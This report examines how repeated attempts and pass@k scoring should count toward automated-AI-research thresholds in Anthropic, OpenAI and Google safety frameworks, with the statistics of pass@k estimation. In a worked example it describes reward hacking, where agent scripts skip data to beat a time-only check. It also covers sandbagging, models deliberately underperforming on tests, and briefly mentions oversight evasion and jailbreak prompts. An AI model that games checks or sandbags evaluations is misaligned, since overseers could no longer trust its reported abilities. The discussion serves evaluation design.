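# How repeated attempts should count in thresholds for automated AI research

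## What are the thresholds, and what counts as an attempt?

In a safety framework, an AI company sets out which abilities would make its models dangerous and which safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have since written their own. A threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Several thresholds concern weapons and hacking. For instance, a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needs guards against that use and better protection against theft. Another threshold concerns AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI.

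The frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its framework to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is looser. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide list on its own. GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that drew on the frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules.

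### Why the frameworks track AI research

The fear is that AI will speed up the development of its own successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop of AI company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters in July 2025. The participants worried mainly that as AI systems do more of the research, people will see less of it and understand less of what they see. Their other main worry was that faster progress would leave less time to notice what a new system can do and to react. In the worst scenarios the gains compound, with each generation of AI building the next one faster. The participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, but most thought it possible and worth preparing for now. Anthropic gives another reason to watch AI R&D, which is that fast enough progress there would quickly bring on every other danger in its framework.

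Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. He thinks the loop might still stall at the second step, because researchers, human or AI, need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour does not create extra chips.

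The evaluation group METR spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so even well-informed parties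 could be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### From a test result to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Staff and outside experts work out how a serious harm could come about and identify the ability that would make it possible. They then choose tests that stand in for that ability, run the model on them and interpret the scores. The test that takes the least work is a comparison with an older model. If the new model scores lower than one the company already judged safe, the assessment can stop there. This works badly once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer registers improvement. Developers then look for the specific skills without which the harm could not happen. For AI research, these tests include engineering tasks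 that human experts have also done, so that the model's score can be compared with theirs.

Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold still requires judgement after the tests are done. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that accompanies the model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but reports that none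 reached High in "AI Self-Improvement", OpenAI's category for automated AI research. To judge that finding, readers need to know how hard the testers tried.

A cybersecurity case from August 2026 illustrates the whole chain. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company could no longer rule out Critical ability. OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored all its uses as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI (2026) later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

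OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had the ability, without waiting for proof. That standard matters a good deal for repeated attempts, because one success among many failures is weak evidence that a model can do a task dependably but fairly strong evidence that it can do the task at all.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists the common techniques. They include writing better prompts, giving the model a command line or internet access, putting it inside a scaffold, and selecting the best of several answers. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it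 tools, memory and a way to act in steps. Because selecting from several answers is one of these techniques, deciding how many attempts to allow is part of elicitation. According to research AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

If testers elicit too little of a model's capability, they may report that a dangerous model is below the threshold. The company then applies the weaker safeguards, and nobody notices the mistake until someone more persistent gets more out of the same model. Wrongly placing a safe model above the threshold leads to extra testing and perhaps some unnecessary precautions. Because missing a dangerous model is so much worse, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for closer examination. It also recommends leaving a margin for techniques discovered after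 release.

The size of the possible error is clearest for the token budget, the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished one particular long simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

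The same choice affects a popular summary measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that proposed the measure, set that rate at 50%. AISI used a stricter 80% for its hacking tasks, and found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

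The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on who would use the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what a realistic adversary could manage. For bioweapons, that adversary may be a novice with a stolen password. For automated AI research, the most relevant user is the company itself, which has expert staff, its own unreleased models and a great many chips, so it can easily try a task twenty times.

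### Twenty runs at a training script

Suppose a company has a script that trains a small language model in 60 minutes. The company asks an AI agent 20 times to rewrite the script so that it trains an equally good model in 45 minutes or less. Each run counts as one attempt because the agent starts from the original script with no memory of the other runs.

| What the agent's rewritten script does | Runs |
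|---|---|
| Trains no faster than before | 12 |
| Crashes | 4 |
| Finishes in 30 minutes by skipping data, and yields a worse model | 3 |
| Finishes in 40 minutes and yields an equally good model | 1 |

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is called pass@1. The estimate here is one in twenty, or 5%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be well under 1% or as high as 25%. Time horizons conventionally use a 50% success rate, and by that standard this task is far beyond the agent.

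Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This batch of 20 contains a success, so a pass@20 score gives the agent full credit for the task. (If the true success rate is 5% per run and the runs are independent, a new batch of 20 would contain a success about 64% of the time.) The same 20 runs can therefore make the agent look nearly hopeless or competent, depending on which score is used, even though both are calculated correctly.

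But pass@20 gives that credit even if no one can tell which run was the good one. Best-of-*n* is more demanding because it scores only one of the *n* attempts, chosen by some rule. The score therefore depends on the verifier, which is whatever judges the attempts, such as a test suite, a measured score, a proof checker, another model or a person. If the company picks one of the 20 scripts at random, it has a 5% chance of getting the good one, no better than with a single try. If it picks the fastest, it gets one of the three that skipped data, and the best-of-20 score is zero. If it also checks the quality of the trained model, it gets the 40-minute script.

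The three 30-minute scripts are examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task. When scored only on time, they beat the legitimate solution, and further attempts would produce more such scripts.

### What people mean by "more attempts"

The 20 runs above were independent retries. None had access to another's work, so the company could have launched them all at once. Pass@k and best-of-*n* measure the results of such retries, but people also use "more attempts" to mean either of two other things.

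One is a longer attempt with a larger token budget. Within a single run, the agent can make a change, watch the script crash, read the error and fix it. It may fail 19 times before it succeeds, and the run will still count as one attempt and one success. An evaluator who refuses to credit one success in 20 separate runs, but lets a single run go on for 20 times as long, is still allowing most of the retries.

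The other kind of repeated attempt is retrying with the benefit of earlier failures. The agent submits a script, learns that it was not good enough, and submits another. These tries are not independent, and the chance of success on the fifth may be quite different from the chance on the first. It also depends on who gives the feedback. A tester who tells the agent after each submission whether it was right is acting as a verifier, which the agent might not have in real research.

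McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested these arrangements separately in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. A model could submit up to 999 answers within a run. In one condition it was told only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, its partial score), and the run ended at the first fully correct submission. Each model ran five times on every task in each condition, so the researchers could compare one long run with several shorter ones using the same total compute.

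Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. Feedback on whether a submission was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. Splitting the budget across parallel runs worked best where the model only answers questions, and worst where it works in a computing environment that keeps the effects of its earlier actions, as it does in the training script task. If the pattern carries over to AI research, which McFadyen and colleagues did not test, 20 short independent runs may be a poor use of the tokens, and a low pass@1 on short runs may be little guide to what one long run would achieve.

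### The question for a threshold

An agent may succeed at AI research only once in many tries. Whether the company should then treat its model as having the ability that the threshold describes depends on the success rate, the verifier and the price of the attempts. The success rate determines how many attempts the company should expect to need, and the verifier determines whether it can identify the successful one.

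The best measure of price is the cost per accepted result, which is all spending on attempts and checking divided by the number of correct results accepted. Suppose each run at the training script costs $10 in computing, and an automatic test of speed and model quality costs almost nothing. The one good script from 20 runs then costs $200, and a company would gladly buy more at that rate. Without the automatic test, suppose an engineer needs an hour to check each run. The agent still has a pass@1 of 5% and still counts as able to do the task under pass@20, but the good script now requires $200 plus 20 hours of the engineer's time. She could perhaps have sped up the training script herself in eight hours.

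## What do current frameworks say about attempts and cost?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each name levels of automated AI research that call for stronger safeguards. None specifies how many attempts a test should allow or how often the model must succeed. Anthropic and Google do set a limit on price. How a company describes whose work the model must do also affects retries and checking.

Some thresholds describe what a model could do, such as replacing a company's researchers, while others describe how the pace of AI progress has changed.

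### Thresholds on what a model can do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI. For now the company tests models only on AI R&D, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. A model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

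Presumably this means that the models may cost up to five times as much as the people. An agent could then fail many times before it succeeds, as long as the total cost stays under the limit. But Anthropic does not say which costs count. The total might include only the computing that the agents themselves use, or also the chips that ran their failed experiments and the pay of anyone who checked the results.

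The phrase "fully substitute" matters more for checking than for retries. Much of a researcher's job is deciding whether a result is real, and a model that replaces every researcher leaves none to do that. The agent that speeds up a training script once in 20 runs has not fully substituted for an engineer who has to spend an hour checking each run, whatever its pass@20. If an automatic test can do the checking, this task no longer needs her. So Anthropic's wording seems to require a verifier that works without the research staff, although it does not mention one. Under this wording, success at any single task is also limited evidence, because the staff as a whole also choose the questions and design the experiments.

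Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar level, "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML is machine learning). A model reaches this level if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, with "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "All-inclusive" is the most useful word on cost in these documents because, on an ordinary reading, it includes the cost of failed attempts and checking.

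Google's cost limit is also lower than Anthropic's. If agents could do all of a company's AI research for three times what its researchers cost, they would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but they probably wouldn't cross Google's until the price fell by about two thirds. A company with a higher cost limit therefore has to act sooner.

"Any team" could mean every team or at least one. If one is enough, agents might reach the level by automating a team whose results a computer can score, such as one that makes training code run faster, even if they were far from automating other teams' work. If it means every team, agents would also have to handle the research that is hardest to check.

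OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for automated AI research. Critical means fully automated AI R&D, and either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator, which should appear before the effects do, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI doesn't specify a price, list of tasks or success rate for this indicator, so it is unclear whether an agent would qualify if it outdid the best human scientists in one attempt out of 20 and did poorly in the other 19. A superhuman agent would count however expensive it was to run, which makes OpenAI's wording the most inclusive of the three frameworks on price.

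A model reaches OpenAI's lower level, High, if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Failed attempts therefore matter only to the extent that they make the assistant less useful. Human research engineers also run many experiments that fail, which is acceptable if they produce a working result in time. But if an engineer spends longer finding the one good script among the assistant's attempts than she would have spent writing it, the assistant hasn't helped her. OpenAI does not explain how it would measure the impact across all its researchers, or whether the cost of computing counts against it.

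OpenAI has already applied this wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the November system card in which the company classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, the first model at that level it has released publicly. GPT-6.2 Sol did not qualify. The classification does not show whether OpenAI used a High model internally before then.

The text behind that decision is apparently still version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI expected to revise it before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra has since reached Critical in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework to cover more of the training process. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

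How much a company loses by counting an occasional success depends on what it must do once a model crosses the threshold. For High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security, whereas High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse and against misaligned models. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Mistakenly rating a model Critical would therefore be extremely disruptive, while a mistaken High rating would be a fairly small burden.

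Anthropic classifies a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". If the company then publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report, its regular account of the dangers its models pose, it must have an outside reviewer examine the unredacted version. Risk Reports must also cover any model that Anthropic deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This requirement avoids the problem of counting attempts because it applies whenever the company finds a model worth using in that way, however often the model fails.

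### Thresholds on the pace of progress

A company can also base a threshold on how fast AI is improving rather than on individual tasks. Anthropic's threshold can be met this way, through what the company calls "dramatic acceleration". This requires observed or expected progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

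Anthropic explains what "double" means in a footnote. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the computing with unchanged algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. Because progress compounds, that year's scaleup would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

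If computing still grew only threefold in the year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, and automation might have to supply the extra progress.

Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that readers could have taken this either way. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1. An agent with cheap retries and a good verifier might therefore double the number of useful results each researcher produces and still leave Anthropic well short of the threshold.

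Repeated attempts make it harder to say what caused a speed-up. Anthropic distinguishes automation from other causes, such as extra staff and extra computing, but each additional attempt uses more computing. If a company doubled its rate of progress by launching 20 agents instead of one, both automation and extra computing would be causes. This would probably count, since Anthropic asks only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause.

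OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, which registers effects after they have begun, requires a much bigger speed-up. The model must bring about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The company must also be able to sustain the faster pace for several months.

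If a normal year again means the footnote's ninefold gain, five times the normal rate would mean five years of progress in one, or 9⁵, which is about 59,000-fold. OpenAI counts in model generations and starts from a different baseline than Anthropic, so this figure is only illustrative, but OpenAI could pass Anthropic's doubling long before its own lagging indicator registered anything.

Google's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" has no numerical threshold. A model reaches it once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google recommends weaker security for this level than for full automation, partly because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into larger systems and workflows. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that depends on retries, because a thief who stole only the model would lack the company's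 private tests for picking out the good runs.

Applying the pace thresholds does not require counting failures. An agent that fails 19 times in 20 contributes whatever its successes add to progress, minus the time people lose in finding them. The thresholds also do not depend on price. OpenAI counts calendar time, so a company that spent heavily on retries to finish in four weeks would meet the lagging indicator, as would one that spent little. The drawback is that some of the acceleration may have to happen before anyone can measure it, although Anthropic's wording, "or expect", allows the company to act on a forecast.

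In the table below, the price column follows the companies' own wording. The columns on failed attempts and checking are inferences from what each threshold requires.

| Threshold | Failed attempts | Checking | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replace all research staff | Acceptable within the cost limit | Must not need research staff | Within a factor of 5 |
| Google: automate the work of any AI research team | Acceptable within the cost limit | Must not need the team | Roughly equal, all-inclusive |
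| OpenAI, High: an engineer-level assistant for every researcher | Matter if they reduce the benefit | Researchers can check, which reduces the benefit | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading): a superhuman research-scientist agent | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging): a model generation in a fifth of the time | Matter only if they slow progress | Matters only if it slows progress | Not stated |
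| Anthropic: double the rate of progress | Matter only if they slow progress | Matters only if it slows progress | Not stated |
| Google: substantially faster progress | Matter only if they slow progress | Matters only if it slows progress | Not stated |

### How hard testers must try

The companies also make promises about elicitation, which bear more directly on attempts. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, so testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI does not mention best-of-*n*, but an adversary who could afford to try again surely would, so the rule's logic favours allowing retries. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

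OpenAI is also studying the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One response it lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real performance. Sandbagging would make a success rate particularly misleading. If a model holds back in 19 runs and succeeds in one, its pass@1 is about 5%, but the one success is better evidence of its ability than the failures.

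The idea of an adversary doesn't fit AI research well, because the user who matters most is the company developing the model. Google explains in a note on its research thresholds that, for other dangers, its tests must be conservative because outsiders may work much harder than its testers to get the most out of a model. In machine learning research, Google does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it also accepts its own progress in speeding up research as evidence, alongside formal tests. This is reasonable for a model that staff have used for months, since they will have found out whether 20 attempts are worth paying for, but it helps much less with a model that has just finished training.

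Google's tests also use what it considers "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute (the computing a model uses while it works), to assess the systems people will probably build with the model as well as the model itself. This wording comes closer to a rule on retries than any other company's. A program that launches 20 attempts, tests them and keeps the best is an obvious system to build, and it would be odd to leave it out when testing a model's ability to do research. But Google decides how many attempts are "appropriate".

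An occasional success could also serve as an early warning. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Success in one run out of 20 would be a natural candidate for such a threshold, but the framework gives no values. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of tracked capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains in an updated note that this tier is intended to spot less extreme risks sooner. However, the tracked level in this area concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, not how well it does research.

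Anthropic has been the most open about testing too few attempts. In October 2024, it reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that it had run some tests without basic techniques such as best-of-*n* or asking the model to reason step by step. It counted this as falling short of the policy, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. So at least one company has treated selection among several attempts as a basic part of a proper test. Anthropic's current policy is vaguer, committing the company to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

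OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, instead describes models by what they do "reliably". It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A typical tier 1 model reliably completes well-defined coding tasks, and a typical tier 2 model reliably completes complex software projects from beginning to end. A model that succeeds in one run out of 20 is not reliable, but a scaffold that kept launching attempts until one passed a sound automatic test could be. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether such a scaffold counts as part of the model.

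In the same document, OpenAI says it will treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, as it did with Astra. This precaution is compatible with the word "reliably", which describes the ability a model must have, because the precaution concerns how much proof OpenAI needs before treating a model as having that ability.

Public rules also call for effort in testing but don't set a number of attempts. Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, such as adjusting the computing a model uses during a test, its scaffold and its tools. Under the chapter, testers should match both the skill of realistic misusers and the setting in which people will use the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises testers to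 match a realistic adversary. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is general guidance for all kinds of organisations and has no rule on repeated attempts.

Of these public standards, the European one has the clearest implication for AI research. If a test must match the setting in which people will use the model, a test limited to one attempt does not match a lab that routinely runs 20 agents on a problem and tests what they produce.

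## How fast does the chance of success grow with more attempts?

Launching 20 agents instead of one helps a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The gain from independent attempts at a single task depends only on the chance that one attempt succeeds. Across a set of tasks, the gain also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which an average score does not show.

### A single task

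Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 5% success rate, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success, 20 attempts give 64%, and 59 attempts give 95%. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.95, so that chance shrinks exponentially. When the success rate p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/p attempts give about 95%. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

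If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is above zero, enough attempts will produce a success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. A threshold that counted one success in any number of attempts would therefore cover almost any model. A framework that credits occasional successes has to limit either the number of attempts or their cost.

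The formula covers only independent retries. Pass@k counts a success whether or not anyone can identify it, so it is an upper bound on what any method of choosing among the attempts can achieve, as Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of runs

Testers never know p exactly. The obvious approach is to make n runs, count the c successes, and put c/n into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, showed that this shortcut is biased. They used a different estimate:

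estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches of k runs that contain no success. Each batch is itself a set of k independent attempts, so on average the share equals (1 − p)^k and the estimate is neither too high nor too low.

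One of the 20 runs at the training script succeeded. A quarter of all possible five-run batches include that run, so the estimated pass@5 is 25%. The shortcut gives 23%, and it is generally too low. The gap is much larger at k = 20. The only possible batch of 20 contains the success, so the estimate is 100%, while the shortcut gives 64%. Neither figure is very reliable. When n equals k, the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many runs as k, which would mean 40 to 80 runs per task for pass@20.

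The runs must also be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who set n to the number of test cases for a single submission, which confuses how thoroughly they checked one program with how many times the model tried.

The best settings for one attempt may be poor for many. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one has to work. A company that tunes its agent for the first attempt and computes pass@100 from runs with those settings will probably underestimate what retries could achieve.

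### Why an average success rate is not enough

Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. If its success rate had been 28.8% on every problem, it would have solved about 74% of them with four attempts each, but even with 100 it solved only 70.2%. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give examples with success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. A hundred attempts are almost certain to produce a success at the two higher rates, but have only a 39% chance of doing so at the lowest.

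Two agents with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@100. To take an extreme case, suppose the average across a set of tasks is 1%. If an agent's success rate is 1% on every task, its pass@100 is about 63%. If it always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the others, its pass@100 is still 1%, and the company gains nothing from the 99 extra attempts at each task.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average gives an upper bound, which real scores reach only if all the tasks are equally hard. Otherwise real scores are lower, because many of the extra attempts go to easy tasks that the agent has already solved.

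Brown and colleagues measured how large the gap can be, using up to 10,000 attempts per task. Their tests included competition mathematics (MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). The fourth column below applies the formula to the average.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If all tasks were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
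| Codex, programming problems | 28.8% | 100 | Almost 100% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | Almost 100% | 56% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |

Retries still helped a great deal. Gemma's score rose more than 300-fold, and DeepSeek's 56% beat the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. All these models are weak by current standards, so the percentages are outdated, though the arithmetic applies to any model.

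### Power-law growth

Brown and colleagues found that a power law often described the share of tasks solved, with the logarithm of that share varying with the number of attempts, k, raised to a fixed power. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a given task fails should fall exponentially with k, which is much faster. They checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts (requests designed to get a model to break its safety rules), and the chance did fall exponentially on each one.

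The slower growth comes from averaging over tasks. The first attempts solve the easy tasks, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. If enough tasks have success rates close to zero, the average failure rate follows a power law even though no single task's failure rate does. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the implication holds in both directions, so a power law at large k also requires this kind of concentration of success rates near zero.

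A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how success rates vary. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). A small α means that many tasks have success rates near zero. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then a product of k factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

The first factor is the chance that the first attempt fails. Each later factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones did. These factors rise towards 1 because each failure is further evidence that the task is hard. For large k, the product shrinks in proportion to k^(−α).

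All four rows below have the same average pass@1 of 1%.

| How success rates vary across tasks | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 100% on one task in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Bay and Yearick calculate that, under the power law, halving the remaining failures requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That factor is 2 when α = 1 and 1,024 when α = 0.1. No company will keep paying for 1,024-fold increases for long.

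Not every set of tasks produces a power law. When attackers tried to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts, so single-attempt success rates did not cluster near zero and the overall success rate rose faster than a power law. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the overall success rate levels off at the share of tasks it can solve. The exponent depends on the mix of tasks, so an exponent measured on school mathematics is probably a poor guide to how much retries would help in AI research.

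### Predicting large k from few runs

The unbiased estimate exists only for k up to n, so estimating the chance of success over thousands of attempts without extrapolating requires running each task thousands of times. This is expensive, especially if one run takes hours. But extrapolating from fewer runs is risky. In the table above, the chances of success in the top two rows are almost identical after 10 attempts but differ by nine percentage points after 1,000.

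The simplest method is to plot the scores for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. When the success rate is 1% on every task, the score rises from 1% to 9.6% over the first 10 attempts. A line through those two points reaches 91% at 100 attempts and 874% at 1,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this kind of regression predicted pass rates above 100% on real data. They also object that the points on the line are not independent, because the scores for different k all come from the same runs.

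Their alternative fits a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task, then computes pass@k from the fitted distribution. This uses how the successes are spread, which an average ignores. They also give each new run to a task with the fewest successes so far, rather than dividing the runs equally, because at large k the score depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks.

One simulation used 256 runs across 64 tasks, about four per task, to predict pass@1,000. The tasks' success rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.000017 for the new fit and 0.030204 for an older method based on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.4 and 17 percentage points. Giving more runs to the hard tasks cut the new fit's typical error to about 0.2 points.

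This test favored the method, since an even spread from 0 to 1 is itself a beta distribution (α = β = 1). But the method's predictions were also the most accurate on real mathematics, coding and jailbreaking data, where Kazdan and colleagues could check them against 10,000 attempts per task. For some models, its squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

The method does worse when the tasks' success rates cluster around a few values. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set of tasks in which half had a 30% success rate and the other half were impossible. The true score levels off at 50% with more attempts, but with only a few runs on each task the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones and predicted too high a score. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which should fit such clusters better.

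Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, found that sixteen runs per task determine average pass@k only up to k = 16, apart from some special cases. Neither curve-fitting nor adding more tasks, even infinitely many, removes this limit, because quite different distributions of success rates can produce exactly the same 16-run results.

In a reanalysis of the 10,000-attempt data from *Large Language Monkeys*, 16 runs per task could only have narrowed pass@1,000 for Llama 3 70B on CodeContests to between 22.5% and 49.7%. The full data gave 28.7%. On MATH, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could have been between 0.003% and 7.6%, a range spanning a factor of more than 2,600.

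The CodeContests range matters more for a capability threshold than the MATH range, even though the unsolved share on CodeContests varies by a factor of only 1.5. The model might be able to solve a quarter of the CodeContests tasks or half of them, whereas its MATH score is at least 92% either way. Running each task 64 times would have given both figures almost exactly, so a moderate increase in testing would have been enough in these cases.

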